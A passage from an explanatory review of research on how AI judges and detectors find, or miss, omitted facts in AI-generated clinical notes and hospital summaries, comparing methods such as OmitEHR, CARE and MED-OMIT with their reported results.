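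The system also treats everything in the record as true. If doctors have copied an outdated heparin plan into four days of notes, VeriFact could find four passages that support it. The LLM's input includes the date of each passage, but changing how the dates appeared made little difference to the results, so the LLM may not have used them much.

Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact does not detect omissions. The LLM's summaries had a median length of 164 words, while the clinicians' had 334. Some of the difference reflects the clinicians' extra sources, and some may be padding. The LLM's summaries had a higher share of supported claims, but that score does not measure whether they left out something the next doctor needed.

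## AI judges asked to find missing facts

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess another system's output. Unlike VeriFact, which starts from the summary, it can read the whole transcript alongside the note, so an evaluator can ask it whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues, who also audited the three scribes, tested this approach in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Judges were good at noticing added or altered facts but performed close to chance on missing ones. They did better when they listed the transcript's facts and checked each one against the note, but even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission.

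### Why clinicians' notes could not be the answer key

To test a judge, researchers need notes with known omissions. The easy approach is to treat the clinician's own note as complete and look for what other notes lack. Fox and colleagues tested this assumption on two public collections that pair simulated consultations with clinician-written notes. An LLM compared 98 of the notes with their transcripts and found that every note differed in at least one way that could affect a patient's care or a reader's understanding. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

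Missing facts were the most common problem. Other notes stated guesses as facts. For example, one clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure partly reflects how strict the AI auditor was, and the notes in one collection are deliberately terse. But even a few gaps make a clinician's note a poor reference for grading a scribe. If the scribe recorded an allergy that the clinician had left out, it could seem to have made the allergy up.

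### How to build a note with one gap

Fox and colleagues therefore built the answer key from the transcripts:

1. An LLM listed the facts that a complete note should contain, using only the transcript.
2. Three further LLM checks looked for facts that were unsupported, trivial or drawn from outside the transcript.
3. An LLM corrected the clinician's note against the list, which produced the clean note.
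4. An LLM made a copy of the clean note with one fact removed, added or altered.
5. Models from two different families checked the change, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

The first step seems reliable. In 27 consultations that the researchers wrote themselves, the LLM found 646 of the 650 facts they had listed in advance.

Facts were hard to remove because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the clinical note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. In most of the others, some of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also made notes in which they deliberately left part of the fact.

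The result was 500 pairs, of which 495 went into the main evaluation:

| Change to the clean note | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fact removed completely | 150 |
| Fact removed, but a fragment remains | 86 |
| Main statement removed, but the fact is restated elsewhere | 57 |
| Fact added | 95 |
| Fact altered | 107 |

LLMs also graded each removed fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact was critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what a clinician does or create a safety risk. Without written criteria, two models agreed on the grades only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the criteria, a different pair of models reached a kappa of 0.66.

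The main weakness is that no independent clinician has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes. The lists were also somewhat longer than those the researchers wrote by hand, so some "omissions" may be details that a busy doctor would choose to leave out.

### Scores for pairs of notes

The main measure is paired discrimination:

Paired discrimination = P(flawed note scores below its clean twin) + ½ × P(tie)

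A perfect judge has a paired discrimination of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. One judge scored the note with the omission below its twin in 27% of pairs, the same in 63% and higher in 10%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices: whether the judge checked faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times with the answers combined. All eight used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off, to match the cost and speed limits of everyday use.

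Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best design did somewhat better on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57), so the low scores are not just due to judges ignoring unimportant details.

### Why a single note is harder

Even 0.63 overstates how well a judge would do in practice, because a hospital has to decide whether to flag a single note without a clean version to compare it with.

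Suppose a judge scores complete notes from 7 to 10, depending on their style, and takes off half a point for a missing allergy. It would score every complete note above the same note without its allergy, so its paired discrimination would be 1. But a note that scores 8 could be complete or missing its allergy, so no cutoff would separate complete notes from incomplete ones.

What matters for a single note is the detection rate, meaning the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags, alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound notes it wrongly flags. These are the results for four of the eight designs:

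| What the judge checks and how | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

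The second design caught 42% of omissions but also flagged a third of complete notes. The last design had the best paired score, but on single notes it flagged those with omissions hardly more often than complete ones. No cutoff on any of the scored designs detected more than 8.3% of omissions while keeping false alarms at or below 10%, the limit that Fox and colleagues set for a usable judge.

### Changing the question

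Most attempts to improve the judges changed how many notes they flagged without making them much better at choosing which ones to flag. Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness raised paired discrimination by about 0.05 on average, but it also raised false alarms. Asking eight times added about 0.04.

The wording of the prompt made a small difference. Composo, where the researchers work, uses a commercial judge whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the instructions to ignore omissions reduced detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding one sentence that told the judge to report significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

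The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that has an LLM study a prompt's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, then keeps the new version if it scores better. For the best of the eight designs, the winning rewrite raised paired discrimination by only 0.004 on new consultations. For another checker, the winning rewrite gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones. A judge tuned on a few dozen notes therefore needs to be tested on others before the result can be trusted.

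Fox and colleagues think omissions are so much harder to catch because a missing fact leaves the judge nothing to point to. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap outside medicine, where models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check whether a listed item belongs, but has to think of a missing item to notice its absence.

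### Missing lines in a poem

The weakness also appears in a much simpler task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted. The models had to name the missing lines. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%.

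The three models Fu and colleagues tested found extra lines much more easily than missing ones. Their F1 scores were nearly 99.5% for finding lines about Harry Potter inserted into poems, but between 30% and 74% for finding lines that had been deleted.

The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which an LLM relates each piece of text to other pieces. Attention needs text to work on, and a gap has none. To test this, they marked each place where a line was missing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because marking the gaps would make the task easier for a person too. Markers also wouldn't help with a clinical note, since anyone who could add them would already have found the gaps.

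These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do much better on poems. Fu and colleagues caution that a perfect score on their test would not show that a model can find omissions in general. A clinical note rewords nearly everything in the conversation and rightly leaves out much of it, so a judge can't compare the two line by line.

### Listing the facts first

An AI judge does better when asked a series of specific questions, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", instead of "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this approach.

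The first splits the work into separate steps. One LLM lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and a further step rechecks any that seem absent. The system flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

The second version is a single prompt that GEPA wrote in an early search. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. The prompt performed poorly with reasoning turned off, probably because the judge had no room to make the list. With reasoning on, the judge gave nearly all complete notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

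| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the separate steps would flag 37 of those 150 notes and 23 complete ones, so about three in five flags would be right. The single prompt would flag 55 notes with omissions and 53 complete ones, so about half of its flags would be right. The single prompt finds more of the notes with omissions, but a doctor has to go back to the whole transcript for each flag. With the separate steps, the doctor knows which fact to look for.

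The separate steps, like other measures of coverage, are poor at detecting invented facts, so a hospital that used them would also need a faithfulness check.

### Why the average hides the missing fact

The separate steps produce a verdict on each fact. Combining these verdicts into a coverage score works poorly because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the score. Complete notes had an average coverage of 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. On a subset of 47 consultations, a coverage cutoff with a 2.1% false-alarm rate detected 7.6% of omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

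This supports capping the total score for a safety-critical omission, a recommendation in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods.

The list explains only part of the improvement. On the same 47 consultations, the plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. This rose to 0.63 when the researchers put the list in its prompt but still asked for one overall score, and to 0.79 when they asked for a separate verdict on each fact.

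The list also has to be selective. A cruder version checked each note against about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them, including 98.7% of complete notes. The severity grades avoid this problem, but an LLM assigns them using written criteria, not clinicians' judgments of which facts matter.

One objection is that the method resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, so it may simply be good at finding the kind of omission they created. They reply that the crude version used different prompts and still had a paired discrimination of 0.80 on the same consultations. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best plain judge gave different answers. Without knowing which answer came from which method, the physician agreed with the separate steps on all ten.

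That physician is an author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample. The same physician graded ten facts whose absence had triggered a flag. They considered all ten clinically material, but rated only one as critical at first and six after a second, unblinded review. The flags may therefore be better for finding real gaps than for judging how serious they are.

### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

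Neither version could detect that a fact's main statement was missing when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The version with separate steps flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single-prompt version flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

In an invented example, the history no longer mentions a patient's fainting, but the plan says "heart tracing because she fainted twice this month". By the definition of coverage used so far, this is not an omission, because the note contains the fact. Excluding the 57 notes like this raises detection to about 31% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt.

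Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such notes they made, so a doctor who reads only one section could miss it. This seems closer to misplaced than missing information, but it can still hurt someone. They suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tested this.

### More reasoning and a different model

The poor results for plain judges come mainly from one model with its reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on helped some prompts much more than others. These are the paired discrimination scores for omissions on the 47 consultations:

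| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about faithfulness and completeness | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The best omission prompt the researchers could write by hand | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GEPA's single prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Plain question with the list of facts | 0.63 | 0.70 |

None of them matched the 0.79 from separate checks without reasoning. Reasoning also made the judges better at spotting added and altered facts, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting missing facts did not close.

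With reasoning on, the plain question did as well as GEPA's prompt, so the single prompt's success may come more from reasoning than from its instruction to list the facts. However, the single prompt was usable because it gave complete notes a perfect 10, and Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain question would do the same.

The advantage narrowed further when the researchers gave the plain question to a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its minimal reasoning setting. Its paired discrimination was still higher for added or altered facts (0.96) than for omissions (0.68). But on single notes, it detected 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. When the researchers flagged every note that scored below 10, detection rose to 44.9% and false alarms to 9.6%, which is within their limit for a usable judge.

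They chose that cutoff after seeing the scores, and it may not work on other notes. Still, asking Gemini a plain question worked about as well as using the elaborate methods with the GPT model. On the 47 consultations, Gemini detected 22.1% of omissions when checking fact by fact and 16.5% as a plain judge, both at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. The case for listing facts is weaker with Gemini, though naming a missing fact is still more useful than giving a score.

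### Results on real scribe notes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has a single planted error. Real notes are messier, so Fox and colleagues also ran three judges on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The audit's panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| Judge, with its original cutoff | Omission notes flagged | Other notes flagged |
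|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three flagged more notes of both kinds because real notes leave out more facts. The separate steps found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark.

Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions. The panel had rejected most suspected omissions, so a note it cleared could still lack something a doctor would want. The true false-alarm rates are probably lower than those in the last column, but nobody knows by how much.

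After the researchers lowered the single prompt's cutoff to suit the real notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. It caught two more notes with omissions than the plain judge and raised eight fewer false alarms. The comparison slightly favors the single prompt, because the researchers chose its new cutoff using the same notes. With the original cutoff, its false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would therefore need to set the cutoff using its own notes, and probably do so again if it changed scribes.

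The separate steps flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission. The most encouraging result is that in 34 of those 45 notes, they identified the fact the panel had found missing. The figure of 34 is approximate because matches were judged by comparing wording.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not the reason

An AI judge that gives only a score could be right by accident. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on a related task, deciding whether a chatbot's answer to a patient's medical question leaves out something important for safety. The study tested three models with three kinds of scoring, from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

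The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete answer scores below a randomly chosen complete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Clinicians using the judges' scores to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Adding examples to the prompts made most of the judges flag many more answers but did not consistently improve their AUC.

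When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission only about a quarter of the time. In 30% of cases their reasons had nothing in common. For example, when a pregnant patient asked about weightlifting, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge's was a missing list of warning signs and conditions such as preeclampsia. Adding the list would still have left out the clinician's warning.

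These comparisons relied partly on other LLMs. GPT-4.1 applied the clinicians' criteria in one of the two datasets, and GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched. In the work on clinical notes, the checklist came from the transcript, but here there is no transcript from which to determine what the answer should contain. That may be why checklists helped so little. On one dataset, the judges used a checklist that an LLM had generated from the question, and their AUC was about 0.5.

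At least one study suggests the opposite. Fox and colleagues cite *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain and colleagues, 2026) as finding that judges had higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations in the replies of mental health chatbots. Hussain and colleagues report that leading judges were right only 52% of the time and that some methods caught almost no hallucinations.

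Fox and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the task and the measure. F1 depends on how common an error is. A judge that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the replies have an omission, but 0.18 if a tenth of them have a hallucination. So a higher F1 for omissions may not mean the judges were better at finding them. Hallucinations may also be harder to catch in counseling, where replies contain fewer checkable facts than clinical notes do.

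### Physicians miss omissions too

The clinician who signs the note is the last safeguard. Fox and colleagues, who did not test clinicians, describe an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors.

People may therefore not share the judges' particular weakness with omissions, but these physicians missed most errors of both kinds. The result may not carry over exactly to clinical notes, because a doctor who signs a scribe's draft was at the visit and may remember what the patient said. Remembering gets harder at the end of a day with 20 patients.

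Reviewers find more omissions when the task is easier. In *CARE*, clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, 12 radiologists found, on average, 61.8% of the words missing from reports, where the surrounding sentence often made the gap easy to notice.

Review helps with some errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But many speech recognition errors are wrong words, which are easier to spot than omissions.

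A doctor's signature is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete. If doctors catch 30% of omissions and a judge catches 25%, and their misses are independent, together they would catch about 48%. They would catch fewer if both tend to miss the same facts. They could also catch more, because confirming one named allergy is much easier for a doctor than noticing that something is missing.

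## Detecting omissions by estimating which facts matter

A doctor can quickly check a missing allergy once a detector has named it, but the detector first has to decide which of several hundred sentences in the notes belonged in the summary of a hospital stay. Researchers at Stanford trained a model to predict this from summaries that clinicians had already written. Two clinicians reviewed its results for 25 AI-written summaries and agreed on an average of 2.8 real omissions per summary, though nobody knows how many the model missed. A system that asked an LLM what was important found about a quarter as many confirmed omissions.

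### How often chart summaries leave things out

AI chart summaries seem to have more omissions than hallucinations, as AI scribes' notes did in most audits. In Kahl and colleagues' test of Epic's summarizer, 46 complaints were about missing information and 5 were about hallucinations or errors. Some summaries drew criticism in the comments even though the physician had marked them as good on the vendor's feedback form.

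The gap was much smaller in a study of emergency care. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize the notes on 100 visits. Two residents compared each summary with the original note and found omissions in 47% of the summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Only a third had no errors. The median note had about 800 words, so GPT-4 left out relevant information even when the source was short.

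The hallucination rate is probably too high for everyday use. The notes had gaps where the hospital had removed details to protect patients' privacy, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations came from GPT-4 filling in a gap. In one of these, the most dangerous error in the study, GPT-4 gave a possible stroke as the cause of a patient's vertigo when the real diagnosis was migraine. On average, though, an emergency physician rated omissions as more harmful than hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7). One summary, for example, left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol.

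The gap was wider at Stanford, where doctors who used an AI tool for discharge summaries gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%, according to MacKenzie in *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, reports the opposite pattern, with 19 hallucinations and only one omission.

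### Learning from summaries that doctors have already written

All these counts required clinicians to read the summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic detector that doesn't need anyone to write down which facts are important. Hospitals already have many years of summaries written by clinicians, and each one shows which parts of the record its author thought worth including.

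The system covers the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the notes from past hospital stays into sentences and removes templated text.
2. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence with the summary that a clinician wrote at the time. It gives the sentence a 2 if the summary states the same fact, a 1 if the sentence supports something in the summary but adds detail, and a 0 if the two are unrelated.
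3. A smaller language model trains on these labels. It learns to predict the probability that a sentence would get a 1 or a 2, which serves as its salience score.
4. For a new patient, the trained model ranks all the sentences in the notes, and the system keeps the 100 with the highest scores, ignoring exact duplicates.
5. An LLM compares each of the 100 with the AI-written summary, using the same three labels. Any sentence that gets a 0 is a candidate omission.

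As a formula:

Candidate omissions = Top_K(S) ∩ {s in S : c(s, B) = 0}

Here S is the set of sentences in the notes, Top_K(S) is the K sentences with the highest salience, B is the AI-written summary and c(s, B) is the coverage label of sentence s. The symbol ∩ means a sentence must be in both sets. Lin and colleagues set K to 100.

In this invented example, K is only 3. The AI-written summary reads: "Admitted with pneumonia. Improved on ceftriaxone and went home."

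| Sentence in the notes | Salience | In the top 3? | Coverage label | Candidate omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started ceftriaxone for pneumonia | 0.95 | Yes | 2 | No |
| Fainted after first dose of new blood pressure drug | 0.90 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Oxygen reduced from 4 liters to 2 as breathing improved | 0.80 | Yes | 1 | No |
| Kidney function worse on day 3 | 0.75 | No | Not checked | No |
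| Daughter visited this afternoon | 0.05 | No | Not checked | No |

The system finds the fainting but misses the kidney problem, which fell just below the cutoff. A larger K would have caught it, but would also have required more checks and probably produced more false alarms. As the oxygen sentence shows, the system also won't report a missing dose or date if the summary mentions the treatment at all, because a score of 1 counts as covered.

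Lin and colleagues used notes from 5,000 internal medicine admissions to a large academic medical center, containing 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labeled 5.9% of the sentences as directly included in the clinician's summary, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. The labeling cost $678. The salience model uses the wording of each sentence, the rest of the admission's notes, and features such as the section heading and how often the sentence recurs.

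### How well the model ranks sentences

Lin and colleagues tested the ranking on 750 admissions that the model had not trained on. Their main measure was AUROC, which is another name for the AUC used to test AI judges. A random ranking of the sentences would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.593 |
| Word frequencies | 0.767 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked what a physician would include | 0.806 |
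| OmitEHR, each sentence on its own | 0.825 |
| OmitEHR, with the rest of the admission | 0.828 |

OmitEHR's lead over GPT-5-mini is small and may come from the labels. GPT-5-mini labeled which sentences were salient, and OmitEHR was trained on about two million of its labels. Two clinicians also labeled 300 of the sentences. They agreed moderately well with each other (kappa 0.65) but less well with GPT-5-mini (0.45 and 0.41). Against the clinicians' labels, GPT-5-mini's ranking had a higher AUROC than OmitEHR's (0.857 vs. 0.820), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the ranking test doesn't show which method is closer to a clinician's judgment.

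The evidence for OmitEHR is stronger when only directly stated facts count. After Lin and colleagues retrained it on those facts, its top 100 sentences contained 78.5% of the sentences that clinicians had directly included, compared with 57.7% for GPT-5-mini. On the 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled, OmitEHR again scored higher, and the difference was significant on one of two measures.

Giving the model the rest of the admission record raised its AUROC by only 0.003, so it may have mostly learned which kinds of sentences doctors tend to include, rather than what matters for a particular patient. General patterns work for a new diagnosis, which nearly always belongs in the summary. But a model that relies on them could easily rank a trip abroad too low when the patient has an unexplained fever, because travel usually doesn't belong there.

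### What two clinicians confirmed

The more useful test is whether doctors agree that the candidates are real omissions. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries of 25 hospital stays, then ran OmitEHR and a comparison system on them. The comparison system differed only in using GPT-5-mini to score the importance of every sentence. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidates from each system for each summary, without knowing which system had produced them.

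| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini for importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top candidate confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |

The figures for both clinicians are more convincing, because a single reviewer may be easy to persuade. The difference between the systems is also larger in these figures. But OmitEHR's advantage came from the candidates after the first, so a doctor who read only the first would have gained little or nothing from it.

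OmitEHR did much better here even though it had no clear lead in ranking on the clinicians' labels, possibly because LLMs tend to pick out the same facts. If GPT-5-mini and Gemini pick the same sentences, Gemini will already have put most of GPT-5-mini's top choices in the summary, leaving the comparison system with weaker ones. A model trained on doctors' choices might be better at finding what an LLM misses. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

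Both clinicians rejected 109 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, usually because the information wasn't important enough. A doctor using the system would therefore have to dismiss many of its flags. The rejections suggest that the clinicians weren't approving everything they saw, but the lists contained no control items, such as trivial sentences or facts already in the summary, so we can't tell how often the clinicians would confirm a false omission. An LLM also explained what each candidate sentence referred to. It gave no verdict, but a clear explanation could still make a fact seem more important.

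The biggest gap in the evidence is that recall, the share of all important omissions that the system finds, has not been measured. To measure it, clinicians would have to read the whole record, about 580 sentences per stay. Without that measurement, the 5.64 confirmed omissions could be nearly all of the important ones or a small fraction. An empty list from OmitEHR would therefore be weak evidence that a summary is complete.

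OmitEHR is cheap enough to run on every summary. It took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the LLM that checked coverage. Having the same LLM score every sentence for importance cost about six times as much. OmitEHR saves money by checking only 100 sentences however long the record is, but that covers just 5% of a hospital stay with 2,000 sentences.

### When past summaries have the same gaps

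OmitEHR's standard is what doctors included, but they don't always include what they should. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* notes that discharge summaries are often incomplete, partly because doctors lack time.

Occasional omissions shouldn't do much damage. If one doctor in five forgets to mention a stopped blood thinner, the model still has four examples that include it. Habitual omissions are a bigger problem. The clinicians in the filmed Veterans Affairs visits often left out psychosocial issues that patients had raised. A model trained on notes like theirs would probably give those issues low scores and so fail to report when an AI summary omitted them.

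Information needs also differ between readers and hospitals. Lin and colleagues studied one hospital and one specialty, and the salience model has no information about who will read the summary. They suggest adding the reader's specialty and clinical question as inputs. A hospital could also train the model on its own summaries, but the model would reproduce the habits of that hospital's doctors.

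### Asking an LLM to rate importance

The obvious alternative is to have an LLM rate each sentence directly. *CARE* does this and adds a statistical limit on how many omissions the system may miss. GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. The system averages the ratings and shows a sentence to the reviewer if:

importance ≥ τ and (1 − coverage) ≥ γ

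The thresholds τ and γ are set using documents with labeled omissions. The procedure starts with thresholds so low that every sentence passes, then tightens them in a fixed order. At each step, it tests whether the system would miss no more than a chosen share of the omissions in an average document, such as 15%. It stops at the first step that fails the test and uses whichever earlier pair of thresholds shows reviewers the fewest sentences. With 95% confidence, the average share of omissions missed in similar documents will be at most 15%. This requires at least 19 labeled documents, because a system that misses 15% of omissions on average could still miss none in 18 documents slightly more than 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ = 0.054).

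The importance and coverage thresholds have to be set together. When the researchers set only the importance threshold this way and then added a coverage threshold without testing the two together, the system missed between 19% and 50% of omissions.

*CARE* reports that the full procedure found 89% to 92% of the labeled omissions in five collections of documents. For long records, however, it did this by showing reviewers most of the source:

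| Source | Average sentences | Labeled as omissions | Shown to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of clinic visits | 52 | 11% | 29% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 49% | 62% |
| Full records for discharge summaries | 359 | 61% | 66% |

A reviewer checking an average discharge summary would have to read about 236 flagged sentences out of the 359 in the patient's record. Most of the flags were correct by the study's own labels, so better thresholds couldn't shorten the list much. GPT-5 did the labeling and judged 61% of the record's sentences important but missing from the summary. The records were about ten times as long as the summaries, so no summary of that length could have included so much. Some of those sentences probably repeat each other, but the label still seems too broad to be a useful definition of an omission.

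The guarantee also depends on these labels. When two clinicians labeled 15 of the clinic visits instead, the system missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. Because the guarantee is an average, the system can still miss omissions in individual summaries. In the three collections with the longest sources, it missed at least one labeled omission in 56% to 94% of documents.

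In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the flags raised the share of omissions brought to the reviewer's attention from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. This measure counts an omission if the system flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, which was not statistically significant. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so the trial doesn't show whether they became more complete.

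CARE limits how much it misses but can produce a list that nobody has time to read. OmitEHR can stop at ten candidates but doesn't limit how much it misses, so the choice between them depends on which drawback a hospital can accept.

### Weighing a fact by its effect on the diagnosis

A fact's importance can also depend on how a doctor would use it. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to summaries of what patients say about their symptoms and medical history. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation and checks which ones the summary omits. It also uses the conversation to list up to ten possible diagnoses, as a doctor might.

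Each omitted fact then gets an importance score, i, of 1 if GPT-4 considers it critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. It also gets a uniqueness score, u. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to, and a fact in a group of n facts has a uniqueness of 1/n. The summary's total penalty is:

Penalty = Σ max(i, u)

The sum covers all the omitted facts. If a fact belongs to several groups, it keeps its highest score.

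Suppose a patient has fever, chills and a headache, which all suggest inflammation, and has eaten iceberg lettuce, the only sign of a possible *Listeria* infection. GPT-4 gives both the chills and the lettuce an importance of 0.1. The penalty for omitting the chills is 1/3, since the fever and headache still suggest inflammation, but the penalty for omitting the lettuce is 1, because nothing else in the summary would lead a doctor to consider *Listeria*. This method handles unusual clues better than a model that has learned what doctors normally include.

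The method works only if the right diagnosis is on the list. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a woman with fatigue who had recently traveled to Vermont. The trip received a weight of just 0.1, but they point out that it could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease. Diagnosis is also only one use of a summary. A penicillin allergy may not explain a patient's cough, but the doctor needs to know about it before choosing an antibiotic.

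Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgments on 330 facts. They agreed with it 80.0% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. These figures are probably too high, because most of GPT-4's answers were already filled in and the doctors only had to change those they disagreed with.

The method is also very strict about omissions. If a patient reports severe pain and the summary mentions only "pain", the method counts the whole fact as missing, whereas OmitEHR would probably count it as covered. A good detector would need a standard between these two, since "severe" matters more for chest pain than for a stubbed toe.

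GPT-4's summaries scored best, with an average of 3.7 omissions. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's narrow lead over GPT-4o may be due to GPT-4 also being the evaluator.

### Checking whether a summary covers a fact

Once a detector has a list of important facts, it still has to decide whether the summary includes each one. Most systems have an LLM compare the texts. Karkehabadi and colleagues instead change the source and measure how a language model responds. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, replaces one fact with a plausible alternative, such as "three quarters" with "two thirds", and leaves the summary alone. It then calculates:

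Change = ℓ(B | X) − ℓ(B | X′)

Here X is the original source, X′ is the altered source and ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the summary B. Altering a fact should change ℓ a lot if the summary includes that fact, because the summary should then fit X′ less well, and only a little if the summary omits it.

On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without, the method had an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the language model. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the AUROC fell to 0.591 to 0.624, so much of the original signal may have come from wording.

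The summaries covered meetings, and each source fit in a window of 3,500 characters, about a third the length of the median resident's note in the Portland intensive care unit. Repetition in a hospital chart could also cause trouble. If ten notes mention the same heparin infusion and the method changes only one, the other nine would still support the summary. The method also cannot choose which facts to test, so it could replace the coverage check in a system like OmitEHR but not the salience model.

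Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of using LLMs to find what an answer leaves out of its sources. They checked 50 outputs from each by hand:

| Method | How it works | Outputs with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Splits the texts into statements and checks which source statements follow from the answer | 48% |
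| Question answering | Writes questions, answers them from each text and compares the results | 66% |
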